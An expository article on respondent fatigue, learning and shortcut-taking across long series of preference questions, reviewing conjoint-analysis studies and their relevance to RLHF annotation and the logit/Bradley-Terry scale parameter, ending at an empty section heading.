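# Respondent fatigue and annotator effort in sequences of preference questions

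## How a series of choices is turned into a measure of preference

Preference elicitation means finding out what people value by asking them to choose between options. Market researchers use it to forecast what customers will buy, and AI developers use it to train language models and robots on human judgements of their behaviour. In both fields, one person usually answers many similar questions in a row. Their answers may improve as they learn the task and get worse as they tire, and a researcher who ignores these changes can mistake them for facts about the person's tastes. Fatigue here means a drop in answer quality caused by earlier questions.

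### The conjoint session

Market researchers use conjoint analysis, and economists who study transport or health run much the same kind of study under the name stated choice experiment or discrete choice experiment. A respondent, meaning someone who answers a survey about their own preferences, works through a series of choice tasks. Bliemer and Rose's *Designing and Conducting Stated Choice Experiments* divides a choice task into a scenario, a set of alternatives, the attribute levels of each alternative, and a means of responding, which is typically a button. In its running example, the respondent wants a laptop to use at home. The respondent sees two laptops side by side, each with a processor, a hard-disk size and a price, clicks on the preferred one, and moves on to the next pair. Questions about eligibility and the respondent's present situation usually come before the choice tasks,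 and questions about attitudes and income come after them.

Three levels for each of the three attributes make 27 possible laptops and 729 possible pairings, so designers show only a selection. Each choice among J alternatives shows that the respondent prefers one to the J − 1 others, so a model with K unknown values needs at least K/(J − 1) tasks. The laptop model of Bliemer and Rose has four unknowns, so it needs at least four tasks, though designers often use two or three times the minimum. If there are too many tasks for one person, they split them into blocks (for example, 24 tasks into four blocks of six) and give each respondent one block. The length of a block depends partly on how many tasks the analyst believes a person can handle before fatigue becomes significant.

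The analyst estimates part-worths from the attribute levels on the screen and the option the respondent clicked. A part-worth is the value a respondent attaches to one level of one attribute, such as a one-terabyte disk, and the value of a whole laptop is normally the sum of its part-worths. Analysts don't ask respondents directly how much storage matters because, as Reynolds, Popova and colleagues (2025) explain in *Discrete choice experiments*, people often fail to see what drives their own judgements or prefer to hide it. In a study of first impressions, for instance, skin colour might sway people who would not name it as an influence.

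### The labelling job

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's comparisons of its outputs. Paid annotators compare responses to the same prompt, and the developer fits a reward model to their comparisons. The reward model gives each output a score, and the developer then trains the language model to produce outputs that score well. *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes the basic record of a comparison as a prompt, two responses, and a label of 1 if the first response is better or 0 if the second is.

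In actual annotation jobs, people usually have to do more than click. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an Nvidia job in which over 6,400 annotators judged more than 40,000 samples. Annotators read a conversation and two candidate replies from different models, then chose one of six grades from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or marked that neither reply was valid. They had to justify each choice in 10 to 50 words, and could search the internet to check facts but could not use language models. Three to five people judged each sample independently, and the researchers averaged the three grades that were closest together.

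Annotation requires much more reading per question than a conjoint study. A laptop task shows six facts. In the data of Wang and colleagues, the average conversation was about 2,600 characters long and the average reply about 1,700, so an annotator had to read about 6,000 characters per question before writing anything. A question count from a conjoint study therefore needs some adjustment before it is applied to annotation.

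The estimates also differ. A conjoint analyst obtains part-worths for a short list of attributes chosen in advance, often separately for each respondent. A reward model usually has no such list and learns to score whole texts from the pooled labels of many annotators. Robotics lies between the two. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) studies robots that show a user a few possible movements at a time and ask which is best. It assumes that the user's reward is a weighted sum of features of the movement, with weights that serve the same purpose as part-worths.

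### The choice model and its scale

One model underlies all of these cases. Suppose that option A has value uA to a person and option B has value uB. At the moment of choice a random disturbance shifts each value, and the person picks whichever option then comes out higher. The disturbance stands for slips, passing moods and anything else the analyst has left out. If the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the difference between two of them follows a logistic distribution, and the probability of choosing A has a simple form:

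P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(uA − uB)))

The number s is the scale. It expresses how closely answers follow the underlying values, and a lower scale means noisier answers.

Marketing researchers and economists call this the logit model. Train (2012), in *Logit*, describes it as the most widely used model of discrete choice and traces it to a 1959 derivation by Luce, which Marschak tied to utility maximisation a year later. In reward learning the same formula is called the Bradley-Terry model, after Bradley and Terry, whose 1952 model estimated players' abilities from the results of pairwise contests. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives each item a latent strength p, so that item i beats item j with probability p_i/(p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score gives the formula above with s equal to 1. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry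 Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), the 2017 paper by Christiano and others that launched much of modern RLHF also drew on Luce, justifying its model as a special case of a choice rule due to Luce and Shepard.

When two options differ in value by 1, a person at scale 1 chooses the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^−1), or 73%. The probability falls to 62% at scale 0.5 and 50% at scale 0. TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model* gives the variance of the noise in each option's value as π²/(6s²), where s is the scale, so halving the scale doubles the noise's standard deviation. A lower scale also reduces accuracy when the options differ by more. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a "temperature", the inverse of the scale, and shows that doubling it reduces a labeller's accuracy on a pair from 90% to 75%. Doubling the temperature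 has the same effect on the labeller's choices as halving the difference in quality between the two options.

An analyst infers values from choices. If a respondent faces the same pair 100 times and chooses A 73 times, the best-fitting value of s(uA − uB) is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. If the respondent chooses A only 62 times, the best fit is about 0.5. The lower figure could mean that the difference in value is half as large, or that the difference is the same but there is twice as much noise, and collecting more answers of the same kind would not show which. In real studies, respondents see many different pairs, and the analyst looks for the set of values that makes all the observed choices as probable as possible, but the same ambiguity remains.

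Hess and Rose show in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that scale multiplies every part-worth and the data identify only the product. Noisier answers therefore look like weaker preferences. Researchers usually set the scale to 1 and let the estimated part-worths absorb it. Reward modelling does the same, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) lists a scale of 1 among the assumptions that produce the Bradley-Terry model. Bierlaire warns in *Derivation of the logit model* that the scale still exists even when the data cannot identify it, and that this matters when someone applies the model in a new context.

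This problem does not affect ratios between part-worths. Suppose that moving from 256 gigabytes to one terabyte is worth 1.0 to a respondent and a $300 price cut is worth 0.5. At scale 0.5 the analyst recovers 0.5 and 0.25, so the larger disk is still worth two price cuts, or $600 if the value of money is linear over that range. Noise that affects every attribute alike therefore makes the estimates less precise but does not change the trade-offs on average. A change in the trade-offs is more serious because it changes the study's conclusions about the product.

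### What the model assumes about a long series

To fit the model to a whole questionnaire, an analyst multiplies together the probabilities of the individual answers. This assumes that the person's values stay the same throughout. The usual version also assumes a constant scale, so the thirtieth answer counts as much as the first. RLHF commonly assumes even more, because it fits one reward function at one fixed scale to all annotators' labels, regardless of when in the working day they gave them. *The More You Ask, the Less You Get*, by Li, Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues, points out that more data is reliably better only while the process that generates the answers stays the same. Extra questions seem purely beneficial when analysts assume that it does.

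A long series can disrupt that process in several ways. Warm-up is an improvement in the quality of answers over the first questions, as the person learns the layout, the range of each attribute and perhaps which attributes they care about. Fatigue lowers the quality of answers, and a tired or bored respondent may end up answering at random. Satisficing means giving an acceptable answer with little effort instead of working out the best one. *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991) covers both respondents who think a question through incompletely and those who don't think it through at all. Adaptation is a shift, as questions accumulate, to ways of deciding that suit the questionnaire and may not match how the person decides elsewhere.

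These can overlap. Fatigue may cause satisficing, but so may a very hard question at the start of a session, before anyone is tired. Li and colleagues use "adaptation" broadly, to include learning, shortcuts and boredom. The distinctions are useful because the changes affect different parts of the model. Warm-up raises the scale, fatigue lowers it, and adaptation changes the part-worths. Satisficing can affect either the scale or the part-worths. Random clicking pushes the scale towards zero, while always choosing the cheaper laptop produces very consistent answers that overstate the importance of price.

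The respondent who picks the cheaper laptop also shows why consistency is a poor guide to what people really prefer. Reliability is how well answers agree with one another, and external validity is how well they predict choices outside the questionnaire. Li and colleagues give the example of an earlier experiment on patience, in which each person made 144 choices between $20 at once and a larger sum later. Because the $20 never changed, participants could learn to ignore it and divide the later sum by the number of days' wait. This rule would give consistent answers in the experiment, but people are unlikely to use it when deciding about saving, where the smaller amount varies and is not always available immediately.

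A change in scale is hard to detect because scale and part-worths can be estimated only as a product. Hess and Rose argue that it is misguided to try to separate random differences in scale between people from random differences in their tastes, and that models that attempt this fit better only because they allow more flexible distributions. They exempt models that tie scale to something measurable about the respondent or the choice setting, though they caution that differences in taste can still contaminate the result. A question's position in the sequence is measurable, so an analyst can hold the part-worths constant, let scale vary with position, and see whether later answers are noisier. This test depends on the part-worths having stayed constant.

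### Noise within a person and disagreement between people

The standard RLHF treatment does not separate an annotator's own noise from disagreement between annotators. If 73% of labels favour response A, every annotator might prefer A by a difference of 1 at scale 1 and sometimes choose B by mistake, or 73% of annotators might firmly prefer A while the rest firmly prefer B. In the idealised setting that *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes, one annotator's label is a random draw from the preferences of the whole population, which blends personal noise with differences of opinion. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives each annotator separate values in its formal model, but the reward in the standard pipeline still comes from the pooled comparisons.

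Collecting several labels for each pair only partly helps. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed data in which at least two annotators judged every response, and found that many open data sets lack this, sometimes because each annotator rates a different subset. Such overlap shows how divided the labels are but not why, since single answers from many people would split 73 to 27 in both of the cases above. A researcher can tell the two cases apart by asking the same person the same question again.

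*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested on a small scale whether people repeat their preferences. Participants compared chatbot responses to their own past queries on a five-point scale, and three days later ten of them repeated 75 comparisons in total with their earlier answers hidden. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. Someone who independently picked a given response with probability 0.8 on each occasion would repeat their choice equally often (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), so the result suggests considerable noise within one person's choices. Participants repeated 74% of the choices they had first graded "much better" and 59% of those they had graded "slightly better", consistent with the model's prediction that choices are more stable when the difference in value is larger. The two groups contained only 46 and 29 comparisons, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Because the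 repeats took place on another day, they measure inconsistency in general and cannot show whether it grows over a sitting.

Conjoint studies have an advantage even when no question repeats, because each respondent sees the same few attributes repeatedly in different combinations. This lets an analyst estimate how part-worths vary between people, assuming that they stay constant within each person. If a respondent starts deciding differently halfway through, that assumption fails, and the change will appear in the model as noise or as an average of the two ways of deciding.

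## Whether answers become noisier as a conjoint session goes on

Most researchers who have looked for fatigue in conjoint sessions found little or none over the first 15 to 30 choice tasks. The best-known exception is a Dutch rail survey whose respondents seemed to answer far less carefully after about a dozen questions. The findings differ partly because researchers can't observe noise directly. They infer it from how well two groups of respondents agree, how strongly an attribute affects choices, how large the estimated scale is at each position in the sequence, how often people pick a plainly worse option, or how well late answers predict an early one. All of these can change for reasons other than fatigue.

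### Agreement between halves of a sample

Johnson and Orme (1996), in *How Many Questions Should You Ask In Choice-Based Conjoint Studies?*, re-analysed 21 commercial data sets on products ranging from beverages to airplanes. The data sets contained about 100,000 choice tasks in all, with 8 to 20 per respondent. The survey software had drawn a different questionnaire for each respondent, so they could estimate average part-worths separately from everyone's first task, everyone's second task, and so on. For each position they split the sample at random into two halves, fitted a logit model to each half, and squared the correlation between the two sets of part-worths. They repeated the split about 400 times in a typical data set. If respondents click at random, the two halves yield unrelated part-worths and the squared correlation falls towards zero.

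In the eight data sets with at least 300 respondents and 10 tasks, the squared correlation averaged 0.724 over tasks 1 to 5 and 0.737 over tasks 6 to 10, peaking at 0.754 on the tenth task. Johnson and Orme also compared the first and second halves of the questionnaire in 20 data sets. The second half was more reliable by 4% on average, or by 1% when they weighted the data sets by sample size. They count 14 of the 20 ratios of second-half to first-half reliability as above 1, but five of those round to 1.00, and the two largest come from samples of 106 and 50 people. They give no standard errors, and only three of the 20 data sets had at least 20 tasks. The results are good evidence against a large decline in reliability, but they only weakly suggest an improvement.

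Johnson and Orme then asked how much the extra tasks were worth. Using the whole questionnaire instead of half of it reduced their measure of error by 28% on average. Doubling the number of respondents should reduce it by 29%, because error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. For estimating average part-worths, another answer from the same person was therefore worth about as much as an answer from someone new. (They add that a study still needs enough people to represent the population.)

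Respondents also got faster. The last few choices in the longest questionnaires took about 12 seconds each, a third as long as the first, and 20 tasks took about five minutes. Johnson and Orme conclude that people become more productive with practice. Steady reliability supports this, but reliability would also hold steady, or even rise, if everyone adopted the same shortcut, such as picking the cheapest product. Price gained weight relative to brand as the sessions went on, so simpler ways of choosing may account for some of the reliability.

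Both authors worked for Sawtooth Software, which makes the program that ran these surveys and stands to gain if long questionnaires work well. They also asked the company's customers for studies with as many tasks as possible, so the data come from firms that already trusted long questionnaires.

### Effect sizes over thirty tasks

Another approach is to take an attribute that clearly matters to people and see whether its effect shrinks. In early 2015, political scientists tried this with 4,921 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid jobs, and 1,613 people from the survey company SSI. Each respondent compared 30 pairs of hypothetical candidates for US president. The profiles listed between 4 and 20 attributes, always including education and party. If fatigue makes people click at random, the effects of both should shrink.

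Among the Mechanical Turk workers, party changed the probability of choosing a candidate by 0.263 in the first task, 0.238 in the second and 0.233 in the thirtieth. The effect of education fell from 0.186 to 0.152 to 0.140 in the same tasks. Together the two attributes explained 10.4% of the variation in choices in the first task, 7.9% in the second and 7.5% in the thirtieth. The SSI sample showed the same pattern. Most of the decline came between the first task and the second, which is too early for fatigue to explain it.

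Each party estimate has a standard error of 0.01, so the difference between tasks 2 and 30 has a standard error of about 0.014 if the errors are independent. Those two estimates alone would be compatible with a true decline of 0.03, roughly an eighth of the effect. But the estimates stayed near the same level from task 2 to task 30, which makes a steady decline of that size unlikely.

Stable effects are more informative here than stable reliability, because respondents who increasingly chose by party would have raised the party effect, and those who increasingly chose by another attribute would have lowered it. Respondents could still have changed in opposite directions and cancelled each other out. The results also may not carry over to harder subjects, such as complicated policy proposals, since most Americans have practice at comparing presidential candidates.

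### Scale by position in the sequence

Transport economists usually test for fatigue by letting the scale vary with a question's position while holding the part-worths constant. They set the scale to 1 at one position and estimate the scale at the other positions relative to it.

Bradley and Daly (1994), in *Use of the logit scaling approach to test for rank-order and fatigue*, applied this test to 243 people interviewed for the Dutch Railways. Respondents chose between pairs of train services that differed in fare, travel time, number of changes and comfort. The first pair had an obvious answer, to check that respondents understood the task, so Bradley and Daly set the scale to 1 at the second pair. The scale was 1.22 at the third, 0.74 at the fifth, 0.62 at the eleventh, 0.37 at the twelfth and 0.24 from the fifteenth onwards. A respondent who picks the better of two trains 73% of the time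 at a scale of 1 would pick it 59% of the time at 0.37 and 56% at 0.24. Few respondents contributed to each estimate, but the decline remained when Bradley and Daly grouped neighbouring positions to get larger samples. They recommended no more than ten or so comparisons in one experiment.

The trade-offs hardly changed when the model allowed for position. The estimated value of an hour's travel time was 11.60 guilders when the model ignored position and 11.56 or 11.24 guilders when it didn't. Bradley and Daly credit the random order of the pairs, which spread the noise evenly over the attributes. They also let all four part-worths vary freely by position and report that the fit did not improve significantly. But the improvement they give (33 log-likelihood units for 45 extra parameters) is significant at the 5% level, though not at the 1% level, so the part-worths may have changed somewhat.

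The way the interview software chose pairs makes it doubtful that fatigue caused the whole decline. Each respondent compared nine train services, and the software showed pairs until it could infer a complete ranking, which took about 13 answers on average. Nine services make 36 pairs, so 13 answers could hardly have settled the ranking unless the software skipped pairs whose answers it could already infer. Someone who has preferred A to B and B to C doesn't need to see A against C, the pair with the widest gap. The pairs left for the end would then tend to be ones that respondent found close.

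Bradley and Daly fitted one set of part-worths to all respondents, so their model ignored differences in which pairs each respondent found close in value. Even an alert person answers close pairs almost at random, which would have lowered the model's estimate of scale. Also, only the respondents whose rankings took longest to settle reached the fifteenth question.

Bradley and Daly checked whether their method could create a decline by itself. When they replaced the real answers with simulated ones that had constant noise, the decline disappeared. But they kept the same pairs that the real respondents had seen, so the simulated answers had no influence on which pairs came late. The check therefore does not rule out this explanation.

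The same article reports a decline in scale that probably has little to do with time. Bus commuters in Stockholm ranked nine cards, each describing a bus service, from best to worst. Bradley and Daly treated each ranking as a series of choices, in which the top card beats all the others, the second card beats those below it, and so on. By the eighth choice, the scale was between 0.19 and 0.24 of its starting value. This decline is as steep as the one in the rail survey, but it follows the cards' rank rather than the order in which people sorted them. Commuters may have taken less care in sorting the options they disliked.

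In *Not bored yet*, Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012) estimated a separate scale for each task position in five transport surveys from four countries. Each survey had randomised the order of tasks for every respondent. If everyone sees the tasks in the same order and the hard ones come last, difficulty can be mistaken for fatigue. They used a simple logit model, which gives everyone the same part-worths, and a mixed logit model, which lets part-worths differ between people instead of counting those differences as noise. The table gives the scale at the last task relative to the first, so a figure below 1 would suggest fatigue.

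| Sample | Respondents | Tasks | Last-task scale, simple logit | Last-task scale, mixed logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta toll road, first sample | 1,563 | 8 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| Atlanta toll road, second sample | 1,146 | 8 | 1.17 | 0.97 |
| Atlanta toll road, third sample | 1,110 | 8 | 1.23 | 1.17 |
| UK rail time, cost and safety | 397 | 15 | 1.61 | 0.87 |
| Danish commuters | 472 | 8 | 1.21 | 2.91 |
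| Danish non-commuters | 1,725 | 8 | 0.61 | 1.97 |
| Sydney commuters | 237 | 16 | 1.34 | 1.78 |
| Sydney non-commuters | 205 | 16 | 1.09 | 1.68 |
| Second Australian city, commuters | 304 | 16 | 1.31 | 1.71 |

In the simple model, only the Danish non-commuters end below 1, and their scale had already dropped to 0.35 by the second task. Hess and colleagues attribute this drop to the first task, in which many people chose the option on the left. Such choices are easy to predict, so the first task looked unusually precise. The scale recovered somewhat after the second task, and the mixed model shows a rise rather than a fall. Many of the figures are imprecise, including the 2.91 for Danish commuters, and the two models sometimes show changes in opposite directions. None of the nine samples shows a steady decline under either model.

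An unusual first task distorts any comparison with it. For the three samples with 16 tasks, comparing the last four tasks with the four before them avoids this problem. On the simple-logit estimates, the average scale in tasks 13 to 16 was 5% higher than in tasks 9 to 12 for Sydney commuters, 6% lower for Sydney non-commuters and 9% lower for commuters in the second Australian city. These differences are small compared with the variation from one task to the next, but they do not rule out a slight late decline that a comparison with the first task would hide.

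Campbell, Boeri and colleagues (2015), in *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments*, compared the start and end of the session with the middle. They interviewed 624 adults in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland about protecting the rare fish of Lough Melvin, a lake on the border. Each person answered 16 tasks, choosing between two conservation schemes that cost money and a free option of doing nothing. In a model that did not let noise differ between respondents, the scale was 12% lower in tasks 13 to 16 than in tasks 9 to 12, a difference of about two standard errors. The scale in the first eight tasks did not differ significantly from the middle. Campbell and colleagues tried several ways of dividing the session and kept the one that generally fitted best, so the evidence for a late decline is a little weaker than the standard error implies.

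They then dropped the assumption that everyone changes in the same way. Their best-fitting model assigns each respondent a probability of belonging to each of seven groups. One group has constant part-worths and constant noise, three have part-worths that change early, late or both, and three have noise that changes early, late or both. The model puts about 66% of respondents in the constant group, about 17% in the three groups with changing part-worths combined, and about 17% in the three with changing noise combined. An average decline of 12% could therefore come from a minority, with most people as consistent at the end as at the beginning.

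However, the minority whose noise changed did not show the pattern expected from fatigue. Their estimated scale was at least 15 times higher in the first eight tasks than in the middle ones, and it rose again in the last four, though the standard error of the late estimate is larger than the estimate itself. A scale as high as the early one means almost no randomness, which would fit people who began with a fixed rule, such as always taking the scheme that saves the most fish, better than people who weighed each option carefully and then tired. Campbell and colleagues themselves suggest that the fall from the early to the middle tasks may reflect fatigue or a loss of belief in the scenario, and that the late rise may reflect learning.

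### Trap questions and predicting an earlier answer

Ekstromer's *Respondent Fatigue in Choice-Based Conjoint* reports a more demanding test. He gave 1,669 people 32 tasks each about mobile payment services, with four options per task and three levels of complexity. The simplest version had a brand, a price and one extra feature. The most complex had five prices, three extra features, and questions about whether the respondent would really use the chosen service and how they would pay. Another 368 people answered only 12 tasks. Ekstromer works for SKIM, a market research firm that contributed data to Johnson and Orme's study, and the paper appeared in Sawtooth Software's conference proceedings.

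Ekstromer first asked respondents whether they had changed their way of choosing during the exercise. In the simplest version, 4.4% of those with 32 tasks said yes, against 4.8% of those with 12. The figures were 7.1% and 5.3% respectively in the middle version, and 6% and 15% in the most complex one. He calls this "stated fatigue", but people can tire without changing strategy, and they can change it for other reasons. The 12-task groups were also small, and the 15% figure represents about 13 people.

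Ekstromer also placed trap questions at tasks 6, 18 and 30, in which one option was plainly inferior to another, for example identical but more expensive. In the two easier versions, the share of people choosing the inferior option stayed between 3% and 6%, with no upward trend. In the most complex version, it rose from 4% at task 6 to 9% at tasks 18 and 30. He concludes that the traps support his hypothesis only at the highest complexity. That group had 507 respondents, so the number choosing the inferior option rose from about 20 to about 46. An increase that large is unlikely to be due to chance, although the later traps may have been harder.

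Trap questions detect only some careless answers. With four options on the screen, someone who clicks at random picks the inferior one only a quarter of the time. If random clicking caused all the errors in the complex version, a rise of five percentage points in the error rate would mean that another 20% of respondents had started to click at random. Traps also miss respondents who have settled on a shortcut. For example, someone who always chooses the cheapest service will pass every trap that depends on price.

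Ekstromer's third check did show a decline. He set aside task 5, fitted models to successive blocks of tasks (6 to 13, 7 to 14, and so on up to 25 to 32), and counted how often each model correctly predicted people's choices in task 5. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The hit rate tended to be lower for later blocks at all three levels of complexity, which Ekstromer takes as evidence that respondents tired.

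The decline has another possible explanation. Suppose a respondent weighs brand and price at task 5 but considers only brand from task 20 onwards. A model fitted to tasks 25 to 32 would describe the later choices perfectly and still get task 5 wrong whenever price decided it. Ekstromer uses nearly the same example to explain why measuring scale alone is not enough, and he defines fatigue broadly enough to cover it. But on that definition, a lower hit rate shows only that later answers differ from task 5. He can call the later answers worse only if task 5 is a better guide to the respondent's preferences.

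He chose task 5 because he expected respondents to have finished learning by then but not to be tired yet. Johnson and Orme's results make this less certain. They compared the part-worths from each task position with those from the whole questionnaire, and the squared correlation averaged 0.836 for tasks 1 to 5 and 0.860 for tasks 6 to 10, so the early answers were slightly less typical of the session as a whole.

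Ekstromer's single early held-out task cannot separate the two explanations, but adding a second near the end would help. If late answers are merely noisy, models fitted to them should predict every task worse than models fitted to early answers, including task 30. If preferences have shifted, the late models should do better than the early ones at task 30 and worse at task 5. Repeating a task early and late would also show how many people changed their answer.

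His last result has more practical use. Starting from tasks 6 to 13, he added one later task at a time and again predicted task 5. The hit rate improved until he had included tasks up to about the 25th, then levelled off and dipped slightly. Lower-quality answers can still improve an estimate. For example, if n measurements each have error variance v, adding one with error variance w makes their average more accurate as long as w is less than v(2n + 1)/n, which is about 2v when n is large. A conjoint model is more complicated than an average, and a shift in preferences would add bias as well as noise, but Ekstromer's result suggests that answers up to about the 25th were not bad enough to harm the estimates.

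### Why the studies disagree

An analyst sees only the net effect of warm-up and fatigue on the scale. If warm-up raises the scale by 2% per task while fatigue lowers it by 2%, the estimated scale stays flat. Hess and colleagues review several earlier studies in which fatigue overtook learning during the session, after six tasks in one study and nine in another. Brazell and Louviere, in an experiment with 96 tasks, suggested that scale rises up to a point and then falls. Bech and others gave respondents 5, 9, 13 or 17 tasks, and found less noise with nine tasks than with five but slightly more with 17 than with five. Both results fit an early gain followed by a gradual loss. A study that stops at eight or ten tasks may therefore record only the gain.

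An experimenter can get around this by giving some people extra work before the conjoint tasks begin. In the UK rail survey that Hess and colleagues analysed, half the respondents answered three questions about what they would pay for time and safety before the 15 choice tasks, and the other half answered them afterwards. The order made no significant difference to the scale. But three questions are little extra work, and because they covered the same topics as the choice tasks, they may also have served as practice.

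The trend can also differ between groups of respondents. *Learning and fatigue during choice experiments* (Savage and Waldman, 2008) compared people who answered questions about high-speed internet service by mail with people who answered online. The quality of the mail answers stayed constant through the series, while that of the online answers declined. Neither group had an interviewer, so the lack of one cannot explain the contrast by itself. People who take surveys online may differ from those who reply by mail, or they may hurry more. However, Hess and colleagues found no clear downward trend in the UK rail survey, which was also online.

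Mechanical Turk workers take surveys often and have a financial reason to pay attention, so their steadiness over 30 tasks may not generalize to people who rarely fill in questionnaires. The SSI respondents probably had less experience and gave similar results, so practice is a less convincing explanation for the steadiness, though they too had signed up to take surveys. It also seems unlikely that people stay consistent only when something is at stake. In three data sets of repeated two-option choices, some hypothetical and some real, economists found no significant learning or fatigue and no significant difference between hypothetical and real choices.

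Drop-out can hide fatigue. If the people who tire most quit halfway through, those who remain will look steady, and an analyst who keeps only completed questionnaires will never see the careless answers the others gave before quitting. Very few of the Mechanical Turk workers left early, so drop-out cannot explain their results. In the Dutch rail survey, selection worked in the opposite direction, because the people who took longest to rank the trains stayed in the interview longest.

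The evidence on complexity is mixed. Trap errors increased only in Ekstromer's most complex version, but the pooled results of the 2015 experiment showed no visible decline even when candidate profiles had as many as 20 attributes. Respondents in the UK rail survey chose most consistently when they traded travel time against money, less so when they traded cost against safety, and least when they traded time against safety. These gaps seemed to widen later in the session, which could mean that respondents put less effort into the harder trade-offs after answering many questions. Hess and colleagues consider this explanation but point out that the overall scale did not fall.

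In these studies, even a "long" session of 30 or so simple tasks probably tests people's concentration over minutes rather than hours. Johnson and Orme's respondents needed about five minutes for 20 tasks.

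## How shortcuts change what later answers measure

Respondents can answer consistently throughout a session while the weight they give to each attribute changes. This happened in the commercial data sets that showed steady reliability. Johnson and Orme measured an attribute's importance by the gap between the part-worths of its best and worst levels, then divided the importance of brand by that of price. In the seven data sets with at least 300 respondents, at least 10 tasks and both attributes, this ratio averaged 1.93 in the first task and 0.99 in the tenth. An analyst who used only the tenth task would therefore infer roughly half the price premium for a favourite brand that the first task implies.

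Extra noise is a poor explanation for the drop in the ratio, because it would leave the ratio unchanged. About three quarters of the drop had happened by the fourth task, when the ratio was 1.22.

Johnson and Orme compared the first and second halves of the questionnaire in 18 data sets. Brand was less important in the second half in 14 of them, and price was more important in 15. The three exceptions for price were the three studies with 20 tasks, which is consistent with most of the shift happening by the tenth task.

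Priorities changed less among respondents who had completed another conjoint exercise before the choice tasks. The ratio of brand to price fell by an average of 6% between the two halves in the eight data sets with an earlier exercise, and by 27% in the ten without one. This suggests that practice drives the shift and carries over from one exercise to the next. But the earlier exercise was not randomly assigned, and the eight results ranged from a 41% fall to a 25% rise.

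Respondents also chose "None" more often as they went on, from 19.8% of first tasks to 23.5% of tenth tasks. Johnson and Orme doubt people were using it to hurry through, because the time spent on a "None" answer did not fall relative to other answers. They suggest people became reluctant to accept a mediocre product after seeing better ones. They conclude that these systematic changes, rather than growth in random noise, should determine how many tasks to give each person.

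### Precision against adaptation

Li and colleagues argue that the analyst learns more about a respondent from each extra question, but the respondent also gets more practice at a task that differs from the decision the analyst wants to forecast. With more questions, the estimate becomes more precise but reflects that decision less closely.

Li and colleagues express this in a simple model. Let X be a person's true preference, meaning the one that governs the behaviour to be predicted. After q questions, the analyst's estimate is

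estimate = X + √(1 − e^(−aq)) · D + E

D is the amount by which the person's fully adapted way of answering departs from X. The factor in front of D grows from 0 towards 1 at a speed set by a. E is ordinary estimation error, whose variance starts at V_E and shrinks by the factor e^(−cq). External validity, here the correlation across people between the estimate and the behaviour, is highest when the unwanted variance from D and E together is smallest. If V_D is the variance of D, that happens at

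q* = ln(c·V_E / (a·V_D)) / (c − a)

as long as c is greater than a and c·V_E is greater than a·V_D.

Reliability can keep rising after validity starts to fall, so a researcher who checks only reliability can miss the loss of validity. For example, if X has a variance of 1, V_D is 0.5, V_E is 2, a is 0.1 and c is 0.5, validity peaks between the seventh and eighth questions. The correlation between the estimate and X is 0.67 after one question, 0.87 after seven and 0.84 after 20. If the same people take the questionnaire twice and adapt in the same way each time, the correlation between their two sets of estimates is 0.46 after one question, 0.95 after seven and almost exactly 1 after 20.

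Under this model, noisier answers delay the peak, because the analyst needs more of them to reach a usable estimate. More efficient questions make it come earlier, as does a larger mismatch between the questionnaire and real life. If people adapt faster than the estimate converges (a greater than c), there may be no peak. Validity then rises throughout, but towards a lower ceiling than it would reach without adaptation, so respondents may have adapted even if a study finds no peak.

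The model assumes that D is unrelated to X, so adaptation can only do harm. This is not always realistic, because someone who learns to skip attributes they don't care about will make the same choices faster. Li and colleagues also accept that adaptation could improve predictions of routine behaviour such as grocery shopping, where people use shortcuts too. The model shows how validity could peak, but testing whether it does requires data on behaviour outside the questionnaire.

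### Tracking what people look at

To get direct evidence that people change how they decide, Li and colleagues ran an online experiment with Mechanical Turk workers. Each question offered a smaller sum soon or a larger sum later, such as $21 now or $27 in 11 days. Participants used the mouse to open boxes that hid the two amounts and the two delays. They answered 16 questions, then the same 16 in the same order, with the amounts altered by 1% or 2% to disguise the repetition. Each set showed delays in either days or hours.

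Counting repeat visits, participants opened an average of 8.9 boxes on the first question and 4.9 on the last. They also increasingly compared amount with amount or delay with delay, instead of reading all of one offer before turning to the other.

Participants' choices were closely tied to what they looked at. Li and colleagues report that when participants opened all four boxes, two showing amounts and two showing delays, they chose the larger, later sum 44% of the time. They chose it 98.5% of the time when they opened only the amounts, and 1.2% of the time when they opened only the delays. A choice made by comparing only the amounts doesn't measure how long someone would wait for an extra dollar.

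The use of such shortcuts grew only slightly, however. Li and colleagues fitted a model that used the boxes opened and the option chosen to estimate which of five strategies a participant was following. The probability of comparing only the amounts rose by about 0.1 percentage points per question, and the probability of weighing all four facts fell by about as much. Over 32 questions, each probability changed by roughly three percentage points.

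Writing the delays in hours instead of days, so that 11 days became 264 hours, roughly halved the odds that a participant would choose the later sum. Evidence that the format also affected the adaptation is weaker. In the first set, comparisons of delays increased more when participants saw hours, and comparisons of amounts increased more when they saw days, but the confidence intervals for the two formats overlap.

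Participants as a group did not become clearly more or less patient as they went on. Li and colleagues think individual changes cancelled out, and they have some evidence for this. Participants whose comparisons of amounts increased most tended to become more patient (a correlation of 0.31). The correlation for comparisons of delays was close to zero and not significant.

Because everyone answered each question twice, Li and colleagues could also check whether participants grew more careless. Participants repeated their first answer about as often for late questions in the set as for early ones (p = 0.75), which is evidence against an increase in random clicking. The result doesn't support adaptation either, because people who changed their method mainly over the first few questions should have reversed those answers more often than later ones.

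The result may also look better than it would have with the full sample. A programming error made the survey skip questions when people clicked too fast, and Li and colleagues dropped the 53 people affected, leaving 300. Those 53 may have included some of the least careful participants.

### Money now or later

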